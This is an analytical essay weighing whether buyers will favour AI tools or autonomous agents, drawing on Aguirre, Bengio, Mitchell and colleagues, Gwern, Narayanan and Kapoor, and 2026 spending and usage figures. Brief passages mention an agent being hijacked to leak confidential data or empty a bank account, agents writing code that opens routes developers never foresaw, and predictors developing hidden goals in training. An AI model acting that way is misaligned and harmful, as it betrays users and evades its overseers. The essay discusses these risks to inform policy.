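His prediction is almost the reverse of the one drawn from the history of space travel. He thinks companies are racing towards AGI because automating human labour could win them a large part of the world's economic output of about $100 trillion a year. He noted that autonomy was lagging but that the big companies were concentrating on it. That has held up well, since the strongest models now finish long software jobs.

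Aguirre recommends "Tool AI", which can have some of the three properties but not all of them at high levels. He proposes legal caps on the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had taken care, while developers of more limited systems would have some legal protection. These measures would be unnecessary if customers had no interest in general autonomous systems.

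People who agree that AI should be a tool may mean different things by "tool." A robotaxi is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, because it carries out its own driving decisions. Drexler counts steering cars as an AI service. For Aguirre, since a robotaxi lacks generality, it could be Tool AI as long as people can control it.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, wants to build AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that is not an agent, to help human researchers and act as a safeguard on agents that others build. Like Aguirre's, this recommendation goes against the trend described in the paper, that the leading companies are increasingly focused on general agents.

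LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio started to pursue the idea, holds that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome to another. In its analysis, agency depends partly on affordances, the actions open to a system, and partly on being directed at a goal. A weather model, for example, predicts rain without aiming to cause or prevent it.

A powerful predictor might develop goals during training without anyone intending it. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* argues that this is unlikely because predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. But training selects predictors that score well rather than picking one at random, so Bengio also needs to show that it does not favour the few with goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety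 case that addresses this danger. Such a case applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, and engineers would have to check that a real system does.

According to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Bengio in April, critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice. They also think it may arrive too late, because the leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio now believes that developers could turn his honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. In principle, anyone with a good enough predictor can do this by using it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve an aim without causing harm, and then carrying out the best one. Karnofsky's agent follows the same two steps. If Bengio is right, developers could have autonomy without today's risks, and his proposal would no longer be a choice of tools over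 agents.

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, object only to the highest of their five levels. They gathered statements about agents from research, industry surveys, product marketing and the news, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and safety. They concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control, for several reasons:

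- Small errors can build up over a series of steps.
- An agent with more access can do more damage. One with access to a bank account, for instance, could empty it.
- An outsider can hijack an agent and instruct it to leak confidential information.
- At the first four levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can block messages to outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code may open routes they never thought of.

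They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by comparing warning systems. The example strongly supports human checks on decisions that nobody can undo, but it is a much weaker argument for having people check every change to a draft program, where mistakes are easy to reverse.

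Some people want fully autonomous AI because they think it would help scientists understand human intelligence. Others expect AGI to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over AGI.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" reports "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. This goes further than the paper's own analysis, in which agents become more helpful with each level of autonomy because they need less guidance. The paper sorts arguments and doesn't measure outcomes, so it has no figures for how often agents at each level cause harm.

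The limit set by Mitchell and colleagues would be hard to apply to coding agents, for example. These agents routinely write and run new code, which puts them at the top of the five-level scale. But Mitchell and colleagues also describe full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and developers usually confine coding agents to a restricted part of a computer. A ban on fully autonomous agents would therefore outlaw ordinary coding agents under the first description but allow nearly all of them under the second.

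## Whether demand favours tools or autonomous agents

Aguirre and others who want to keep AI a tool assume that companies would otherwise sell agents. The argument from space assumes that most buyers will choose tools of their own accord. The economic case for expecting this has five premises:

1. Buyers want dependable results on well-defined jobs.
2. Mistakes can cost far more than the labour an agent saves, and somebody is liable for them.
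3. People want to stay in control of work that matters to them.
4. A system built for one job costs less to run than one that can do many.
5. Organisations change slowly, which keeps people in charge.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes much of this case. They expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They think a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. They expect market forces to bring this about, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to make commercial sense.

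### Dependable results

Narayanan's group at Princeton University measures the reliability of agents as well as their accuracy, and he described the results in a conference keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). An agent that scores 70 percent on a test might always succeed on the same 70 percent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30 percent of the time. A company with 100 tasks could give the consistent agent the 70 it can do and stop checking them, but it would have to check all 100 of the erratic agent's tasks to find the 30 failures. None of the agent tests that the group examined distinguished between these two kinds of agent.

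The group measured how consistently agents perform, how well they tolerate small changes in their surroundings, whether they detect their own failures, and whether people can undo the damage. Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes the paper as a proposal to measure reliability separately so that developers can close the gap.

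Narayanan concludes that, for now, buyers can have only two of three things in an agent: generality, automation and use in high-stakes tasks. A robotaxi gives up generality. A coding agent whose work an engineer reviews gives up some automation. An agent that sorts holiday photographs can be both general and automated, because little depends on the result.

Jobs are also harder to define than they seem. Jeffries argues in *No, AI won’t take all the jobs. Here’s why* that even repetitive jobs involve hundreds of small decisions that people make without noticing, and that customers often don't know what they want until they have seen a few attempts. He describes a customer who crashed a Taco Bell drive-through's AI system by ordering 18,000 waters. Jeffries runs a start-up that makes AI agents, so his doubts about them go against his commercial interest.

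Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, replies that people rarely want a tool's output for its own sake. A driver asks Google Maps for a route in order to get somewhere, and would rather arrive without driving. Likewise, an investor would rather have the profits than excellent advice on which shares to buy. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, also attributes the laboratories' work on agents to user demand.

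Gwern also argues that agents will be better than tools at thinking. An agent can always choose to only answer, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Often it should be better, because it can decide what to look up, which experiment to run next and how long to work on a problem. In a medical trial, for example, researchers who check the results as they come in can sometimes stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need.

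This is a strong argument about what agents can do, and the success of coding agents that run their own tests supports it. But Gwern adds the condition that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and Narayanan's results suggest that agents were still slow to learn this in mid-2026. Buyers may want to delegate whole tasks and still reject agents that fail too often.

### What a mistake costs

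How often is too often depends on the price of a mistake. A simple model with invented figures shows how. Suppose a person with a tool needs $1 of computing and two hours of work at $60 an hour, and 1 percent of the finished tasks contain an error that nobody notices. An agent needs $10 of computing and 15 minutes of a person's time for checking, and 3 percent of its tasks contain an unnoticed error. Before errors, the tool costs $121 a task and the agent costs $25. The agent is cheaper overall as long as an error costs less than:

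(tool's cost − agent's cost) / (agent's error rate − tool's error rate) = ($121 − $25) / (0.03 − 0.01) = $4,800

The next table adds the expected cost of errors for four jobs, assuming they all take the same time and have the same error rates.

| Job (illustrative) | Cost of an unnoticed error | Total with tool | Total with agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a product description | $50 | $121.50 | $26.50 |
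| Repairing a program that only staff use | $1,000 | $131 | $55 |
| Preparing a company's tax return | $10,000 | $221 | $325 |
| Changing a live customer database | $500,000 | $5,121 | $15,025 |

The $4,800 threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to the agent | Agent is cheaper if an error costs less than |
|---|---|
| None | $4,800 |
| Checking takes one hour | $2,550 |
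| Checking takes 90 minutes | $1,050 |
| Checking takes two hours | Never cheaper |
| 10% of tasks contain an unnoticed error | About $1,070 |
| 2% of tasks contain an unnoticed error | $9,600 |
| 1% of tasks contain an unnoticed error | Always cheaper |
| Computing costs $100 | $300 |

The rows with longer checking put the agent at a disadvantage, because they assume that the extra time finds no extra errors. Suppose instead that a full hour of checking brings the agent's unnoticed errors down to 1 percent. The agent then costs $70 a task and is as reliable as the person with the tool, so it is cheaper however much an error costs. Even when mistakes are expensive, tools are the better choice only if checking the work properly takes almost as long as doing it, or longer.

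Some work is much easier to check than other work. Software tests can check much of a program's behaviour in seconds, and a computer can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable language. To check a legal brief, a lawyer has to open every case it cites. Jeffries mentions lawyers in Britain who faced fines over invented citations. He calls checking a "silent tax" and observes that the people best able to do it are the skilled workers the agent was meant to replace.

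He also quotes the programmer Victor Taelin, who wrote a full software specification and had a working prototype about three days later. Taelin wrote no more than 1 percent of the code and spent 95 percent of the time playing games, but he had to step in every 30 minutes. He said the AI had automated either 95 percent of his job or none of it, since it could not have finished even the first module without him. An employer would still need an expert, but if each project takes 5 percent of that expert's time, one person could in theory supervise twenty projects.

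Jeffries also argues that agents will be too expensive to run. His three engineers used coding agents that would have cost about $8,000 a month at the normal price for computing, although their subscriptions cost only $600. He expects a full-time digital worker to cost $5,000 to $20,000 a month and thinks most companies will find people cheaper. His own figures only weakly support this. The $8,000 comes to about $16 for each hour an engineer worked. An agent that ran day and night for $20,000 a month would cost about $27 an hour, less than half the $60 in the model. It would have to be much slower or much worse than a person to cost more for the same work. His figures also date from 2025, the time of GPT-5.

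All of this assumes that the buyer pays for the mistake. Suppose an error on the tax return does $10,000 of damage but the buyer bears only $3,000 of it. The tool still has the lower total cost, but the buyer's costs are $151 with the tool and $115 with the agent, so the buyer will choose the agent. Liability therefore favours tools only where courts, insurers or regulators make the buyer or the developer pay for most of the harm.

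### Keeping a person in the loop

People may want control for its own sake, and Gwern's answer is that they will find it expensive. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Here h is the share of the original time taken by a person's step, and s is how many times faster the machine does everything else. If the person accounts for half the time, the process can never run more than twice as fast, however fast the machine becomes. In high-frequency stock trading, where programs compete over tiny fractions of a second, a firm that waited for a person's approval would always be too slow. Gwern connects this with the collapse of Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose faulty software lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012. Rival firms kept trading by machine afterwards,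 because they would have had no business if a person had to approve each trade.

Gwern's other example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the machine suggested moves and the person chose among them. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People now mostly prepare the computer's openings. Gwern expects people in other fields to lose their skills too, as drivers who follow satellite navigation do, until they make more errors than they correct.

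Narayanan and Kapoor agree that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation. They write that the person ends up approving everything unread, or the company loses to a less careful competitor. They dispute only that companies must therefore give up control. Companies can audit a system before they use it, monitor it and step in when it behaves oddly, limit what it can reach, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. In a nuclear reactor, for example, automatic devices handle whatever needs superhuman speed, while people control the plant as a whole.

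"AI as Normal Technology" argues that chess is exceptional. In most work, human speed is not the limiting factor, and people who use AI will do about as well as AI alone, according to the paper. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

Amdahl's law can also support the case for tools. Narayanan divides software development into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. He estimates that the middle part is perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly, the whole job would go only one and a half times as fast. Gwern would see this as a reason to automate the other two-thirds. Narayanan thinks AI has not shortened the deciding and delivering, and he expects both to grow as code becomes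 easier to produce.

In the illustrative model, buyers have much more reason to adopt a supervised agent than to remove the supervisor. Switching from the tool to the supervised agent saves $96 a task, while dropping the last 15 minutes of checking saves only another $15. If unnoticed errors then rose from 3 to 6 percent, dropping the check would be worthwhile only when an error cost less than $500. The exceptions are jobs like share trading, where a 15-minute delay makes the work worthless.

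Narayanan and Kapoor therefore describe mostly a world of supervised agents. Their account counts as evidence for tool AI only if "tool" includes systems that carry out whole jobs while people set limits, watch for trouble and inspect a sample of the results.

### Full automation and the market for labour

Mechanize, a start-up that builds practice environments for training agents, was founded on the opposite forecast. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the choice between tools and agents a false one. They accept that AI will assist workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited, but they expect systems that replace workers completely to outcompete the alternatives in the long run.

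A person with a better vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm can still clean only one room at a time. With autonomous robots, a company could build a thousand machines and clean a thousand rooms at once without hiring anyone. In the illustrative model, a person using a tool finishes four tasks in an eight-hour day, while a person checking agents gets through 32. If no person has to be involved, output depends only on how many machines the company can afford. Comparing the cost of a single task misses this advantage, which matters most where skilled people are scarce.

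*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Mechanize measures its potential market by what workers earn, which is about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. A 2023 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, cited by Jeffries, found that an AI tool raised the productivity of more than 5,000 call-centre workers by 14 percent on average, with the largest gains among the least experienced. For a worker paid $50,000 a year, 14 percent more output is worth about $7,000 to an employer, while an agent that did the whole job would be worth up to $50,000.

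But $60 trillion is a poor guide to what anyone could earn by selling such agents. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when a task is automated, its price usually falls steeply relative to that of human labour, and people move on to tasks that machines don't yet do. According to the Carnegie Endowment, three in five jobs held in 2018 were in occupations unknown in 1940. If rival companies could all do a $120 job for $25, competition would push the price towards $25, and most of the savings would go to customers. Those savings would still be a good reason to buy agents, even if companies like Mechanize earned little.

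Barnett and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can prevent full automation. They say countries could limit nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job for nearly the same price, but few countries that wanted nuclear weapons could find a substitute. They also cite inventions that two people made independently at almost the same time, such as the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886, as evidence that technologies arrive in a more or less fixed order.

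Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that a society can know of a technology for centuries without using it. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not build carts. He accepts that incentives are powerful but says people can change which technology becomes competitive first. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with coal, and governments subsidised it until mass production made it cheap.

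He expects something similar for AI that helps people with their work, for two reasons. Workers whose jobs are at risk will pay for anything that keeps them employed, and there are many more workers than employers. Products with many individual customers also tend to improve faster than products for large companies, because their makers get feedback sooner. He warns that this market could disappear if too many people lose their incomes first.

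Drago's argument is persuasive against the claim that the outcome is fixed, but weaker as a forecast that tools will win. Workers are numerous, but employers control most of the money that pays for work, and an employer who can get a task done for $25 has little reason to pay $121. His evidence that agents were still unreliable comes from 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. He also cites Apollo as proof that people can develop technology outside normal economic incentives. Apollo is a good example, but the Moon flights ended when the government stopped paying for them, and tools that depended on subsidy would face the same risk.

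One of Drago's proposed alternatives is itself an agent. Each person would have one, trained on their data and loyal to them alone, to complete tasks and trade information on their behalf. Drago's company is building such systems. If they succeed, workers rather than employers would own the agents, but agents would still do much of the work. Both sides have a commercial interest in this dispute, since Drago wants customers and Mechanize used its essay to recruit engineers.

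The prediction in Brynjolfsson's 2022 essay *The Turing Trap* is closer to Mechanize's, although the essay is often cited in favour of tools. He argued that AI which helps people do new things can create far more value than AI which copies what they already do. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, people would have had plenty of leisure, pottery and tunics, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. But he feared that researchers, companies and governments have too much incentive to replace workers, partly because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital. His argument gives governments a reason to encourage tools, and it suggests that without their help, demand may favour replacing workers even when society would gain more from tools.

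### How far slow adoption keeps people in charge

When factories first got electricity, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, changed nothing else and gained little. Narayanan says it took 40 years to learn to put power wherever it was needed and rearrange the building around the assembly line. He expects the same of agents that companies buy as direct replacements for employees. In a later guide to their thesis, AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor write that more capable models will not remove such barriers by themselves. They give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

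Gwern largely agrees about the pace. In *‘tech economics’ directory*, he says automation is slow because companies are built around people and have to redesign their processes before they can make use of anything else. But he adds that the unused potential builds up, so a crisis can cause sudden change. A new company with no old processes could also use agents from the start.

Slow adoption delays tools as well as agents, so it is good evidence about when advanced AI will be widely used but poor evidence about what form it will take. Factories took a long time to reorganise around electricity, but it eventually replaced their steam engines and did far more of the work than the first owners had imagined. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens similarly argues that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the labour market of 2035 and still miss how different the eventual change will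 be from earlier ones. Mechanize also accepts, in *How to fully automate software engineering*, that the transition will take time. It expects AI to write nearly all code soon without most engineering jobs disappearing immediately, just as programmers kept their jobs when compilers began to write machine code for them.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes objects to comparing AI with earlier machines. He thinks many economists assume without argument that AI will always be a tool people use, because they classify everything that goes into production as either labour or capital. Demand for labour grows with the population because newcomers find new things to do, while the price of a machine falls as factories make more of it. Both effects would apply to a system that could do everything a worker does, including starting businesses and building more systems like itself. Its price could keep falling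 while demand for it kept rising, and the economy might grow much faster than it ever has.

Some economists replied that their colleagues already study this possibility, and that Byrnes was criticising certain people's habits, not the discipline. Others asked who would buy all the output, since machines don't want films or cars. Byrnes answered that spending on ambitious projects, such as rockets or a cure for cancer, supports an economy just as well. His criticism seriously weakens the inference that AI must remain a tool because every earlier machine did. But it concerns machines that can replace people at everything, so it does not show what companies will prefer while machines can do only part of a job reliably.

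### One model for many jobs

Buyers might want one model that can do many jobs whether or not they let it act alone. Specialised systems are often cheaper per request, but they also have to earn back their development costs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a general model costs 10 cents a request, while a specialised one costs 1 cent but takes $1 million to develop. The specialised model pays for itself after about 11 million requests. A large card network that screens payments for fraud would reach that number within a day, but a small law firm with a few hundred questions a week would take centuries.

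Demand for general systems is likely to come from the enormous variety of small jobs, each too rare to justify its own system. Specialised systems suit work that is very frequent, or so dangerous that the buyer wants a machine with few ways to go wrong. Under Narayanan's rule, a buyer who insists on automating such high-stakes work has to give up generality. Drago hopes that developers will go much further and build the equivalent of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, for one important problem after another.

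Buyers can also combine tools and agents. A general agent can pass a protein sequence to AlphaFold or a sum to a calculator, much as an employee would. Because specialised systems are cheap, the agent has a reason to use them, but their low price is only weak evidence that advanced AI as a whole will be narrow.

Narayanan argues that reliability means different things in different jobs. A company that automates its invoices wants the same result every time, whereas a novelist looking for ideas wants variety. He recommends that developers train agents differently for these two kinds of work, which they mostly don't do at present. If they follow his advice, buyers will see more specialised products, even if those products run on the same general model.

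### Who wants a humanlike machine

Demand for human likeness is another separate matter, and companionship is the clearest example. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their guide that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers. Stross, Naam and Pinker had all doubted that customers would want machines with humanlike minds. Many users were angry when they lost the "personality" of GPT-4, and O'Reilly quotes Narayanan calling such changes "a whole new switching cost". Unlike someone who replaces a calculator, someone who changes companions loses a familiar character. That gives companies a commercial reason to make their products more like people, including those they sell mainly for work.

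Even so, a companion that refused to talk or asked for a raise would probably sell as badly as Naam's opinionated car. Customers appear to want a system that is warm, remembers them and behaves consistently, but still serves them.

Some customers in shops, banks and restaurants want to deal with a person. Jeffries says he would still prefer a friendly, funny human waiter to a perfect robot, and points out that banks kept their tellers after cash machines arrived. This preference protects some jobs from both tools and agents. Since customers who value the person will not accept an imitation, and those who only want cash are happy with a cash machine, the preference is no reason to build a humanlike machine.

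Workplaces may create demand for a humanlike body. Barnett and colleagues chose a humanoid robot for their example of room cleaning, but their argument depends entirely on its autonomy, since a thousand wheeled robots that needed no supervision would replace just as many cleaners. Legs and hands are useful because people designed stairs, door handles and vacuum cleaners for their own bodies. The owner of a new warehouse can lay out the building for wheels instead, as factory owners eventually laid out their factories for electric motors. A family in an old house with a steep staircase is much less likely to rebuild the house to use a cheaper robot.

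## What spending, revenue and use show so far

By late 2026, businesses had spent enough on AI to test some of these economic arguments against what buyers do. The evidence comes from investment, revenue and records of use, which are easy to confuse. Investment depends on what financiers and managers expect customers to want, while revenue comes from what customers have already bought. Neither shows how much work people let a system do alone, because a customer can pay for an agent and then check everything it does. Records of use come closest to showing this, but they are the scarcest of the three.

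### What investors have paid for

Most of the money goes into data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, up from about $640 billion in their January forecasts. Microsoft recently lowered its forecast by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

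Some of this spending meets existing demand, since Alphabet and Microsoft both reported strong growth in their cloud businesses (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). But the spending is weak evidence about the form of AI, because the same chips can run a chatbot, a coding agent or a program that chooses advertisements, and data centre owners can switch between them as demand changes.

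Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), which takes the figure from the prospectus the company amended on 2 November. The total includes $70 billion due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The company's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, so the $70 billion is about equal to a year of operating expenses at that rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments outside the total.

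These commitments are not money that investors have handed over. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion by October and still held $131 billion. Adding the commitments to the capital spending of the big computing companies would count some of the same computers twice, because about $121 billion of Anthropic's total will go to Google's cloud business, and Google is building data centres partly to serve customers like Anthropic.

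Funding for specialised companies is more informative about form, because a company that makes only agents cannot easily switch to something else. By their own announcements:

- Anysphere, which makes the coding product Cursor, raised $2.3 billion in November 2025, at a valuation of $29.3 billion.
- Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, raised $350 million in September 2025, at $10 billion.
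- Figure, which makes humanoid robots, raised over $1 billion the same month, at $39 billion.
- Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, at $126 billion.

Investors valued Figure more highly than Anysphere, although Anysphere's Cursor was already bringing in over $1 billion a year and Figure had sold very little. They were evidently willing to invest in humanlike robots well before customers were buying many of them. The largest of these four investments went to Waymo's robotaxis, which are autonomous but do only one job.

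Investors have also begun to treat the leading AI companies differently from one another. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November. OpenAI had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Both companies sell agents, so this difference is better evidence about their finances than about what kind of AI investors prefer.

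### What customers have paid

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent.

The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributed the loss mainly to buying $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge, unrelated to what customers pay, that arose because its convertible notes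 had become more valuable.

OpenAI does not publish accounts, so its figures come from what it told investors. Its third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
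| Multiple of revenue a year earlier | 12.3 | 2.6 |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Origin of the figures | Unaudited accounts in a prospectus | Press reports |

OpenAI's loss of $10.9 billion is 109 percent of its revenue, the same as its adjusted margin, so the figure evidently leaves out some costs. Landymore gives a loss of $13.5 billion, which may include them. The revenue figures are not quite comparable either. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) that Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Part of Anthropic's lead in revenue therefore comes from this difference in accounting.

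Businesses account for most of OpenAI's recent growth. Its chief financial officer said business revenue had doubled since the second quarter and consumer revenue had risen 20 percent, leaving the two about equal (孙, 2026, *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*). That implies business revenue rose from $2.5 billion to $5 billion, and consumer revenue from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion. The company had meanwhile moved resources to its coding agent, Codex, and dropped a video app. The Straits Times credits its recovery to better models, lower prices and more attention to agents.

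The recovery then stalled. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what the company had hoped for, because existing customers had not increased their spending. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, connects the stall with the reception of the company's newest model. Customers might have gone to a rival, or the first rush to buy agents might have passed. Anthropic's fourth-quarter results should help distinguish these explanations.

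Revenue also understates growth in the amount of work, because prices are falling. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The company told investors that its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, cut customers' costs per task by about 40 percent compared with its predecessor.

### How much of it pays for coding agents

The clearest evidence of demand for agents comes from programming. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic. Menlo surveyed nearly 400 people who decide on AI spending at American companies and checked the answers against an estimate built from sellers' revenue. In the table, the total for 2025 comes from Menlo Ventures (2025), and the other amounts for that year follow from the growth rates.

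| Business spending on AI applications | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex | About $1 billion | $24.0 billion | About 24 times |
| Other coding products | $3.5 billion | $10.1 billion | 2.9 times |
| Chatbots for businesses | $8.3 billion | $25.0 billion | 3.0 times |
| Everything else | About $6 billion | $18.2 billion | About 3 times |
| Total | $19 billion | $77.3 billion | 4.1 times |

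Two coding agents accounted for 31 percent of spending in 2026, up from about 5 percent the year before. The premise that customers will not pay for autonomous AI is therefore wrong, at least for programming. But spending on everything else tripled over the same period, so agents have not grown by replacing tools.

The $24 billion may be a current annual rate and not the amount customers paid during 2026, though the growth is very large either way. The data company TickerTrends estimates that Claude Code's annualised revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to over $14 billion in June and $15.1 billion on 10 August, according to 字母榜's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). If it has grown slowly since then, Claude Code will earn around $11 billion in 2026. Codex would have to earn the other $13 billion for the year's total to reach $24 billion, which is hard to believe when all of OpenAI's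 business customers together paid $5 billion in its best quarter so far.

Claude Code also accounts for a smaller share of Anthropic's revenue than its fame suggests. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by the end of July. TickerTrends put Claude Code's at $14.4 billion at about that time, or 22 percent of the total. Much of the rest comes from businesses that connect Anthropic's models to their own software. Some of them also sell coding agents, so the true share for programming is higher, but nobody outside the company can calculate it.

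Other estimates of the whole market vary even more. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four figures for 2025, ranging from Menlo's $37 billion for all American business spending on generative AI to the consultancy Gartner's $1.478 trillion, which includes hardware such as phones and PCs with AI chips. Because the figures measure different things, people can choose one that makes AI look like a niche or one that makes it look like a large part of the economy.

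Spending is lower outside programming. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that companies with large Anthropic business accounts spend an average of less than $75 a month on Claude for each employee who doesn't write code. That would pay for an hour and a quarter of labour at the $60 an hour used in the break-even model. An agent could do far more work than that for $75, so these employees may use Claude for more than advice, but few of their employers can be running agents for them all day.

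In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office work that can read files and operate other programs. The company told investors that Cowork had been adopted faster than Claude Code had at the same stage. In September it began to merge Cowork with its ordinary chatbot, letting users ask a question and then hand over a long job in the same conversation. The merger will make it harder to tell from revenue whether customers are paying for a tool or an agent, because one subscription will cover both.

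### What people let AI do alone

Anthropic regularly samples conversations with Claude and uses a program to sort them without staff reading them. The company's Economic Index calls a conversation "automation" when the user hands over a task with little further discussion, and "augmentation" when the user works with Claude by revising a draft, learning something or asking for feedback. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI staff and academic economists, sorts ChatGPT messages in a similar way. Its categories include "doing", when the user wants a finished product, and "asking", when the user wants information or advice.

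| Sample | Delegation | Assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude used through business software, August 2025 | 77% | – |
| Claude chatbot, August 2025 | About 50% | Slightly less |
| Claude chatbot, November 2025 | 45% | 52% |
| Claude chatbot, 5–12 February 2026 | – | 53% |
| ChatGPT, consumer accounts, May 2024 to June 2025 | 40% ("doing") | 49% ("asking") |

The business figure comes from Anthropic's September 2025 report, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). People who type into a chatbot are split about evenly between handing tasks over to it and working with it, and that split has hardly changed even though the models have improved a great deal. If people delegated as much as the technology allowed, the share who delegate should have risen.

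Companies that connect Claude to their own software appear much keener to delegate, but the 77 percent counted as automation includes a lot of what other people would call tool AI. Suppose an insurer's software sends Claude 10,000 letters a day to be assigned to departments. Every request would probably count as automation, because nobody discusses it with Claude. Yet Claude only returns a label each time, which puts it near the bottom of the autonomy scale that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. Someone who asks the chatbot for a complete cover letter also counts as delegating, even though they decide whether to send it.

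The trend in business use is also unclear. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly in both the chatbot and business software. PPC Land reports a sharp fall in automation in business software but attributes it to a change in how the classifier treated certain workflows. The sample was large, at a million conversations, but it came from a single week, and programmers were moving their work from the chatbot to Claude Code during the same period. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, Claude Code made up a growing share of business traffic. People could therefore be delegating more overall while the chatbot's figures stay the same.

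A better measure is how long people leave an agent alone. Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined sessions with Claude Code. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have stopped approving every step and instead watch and step in when something goes wrong, which is the kind of supervision Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt.

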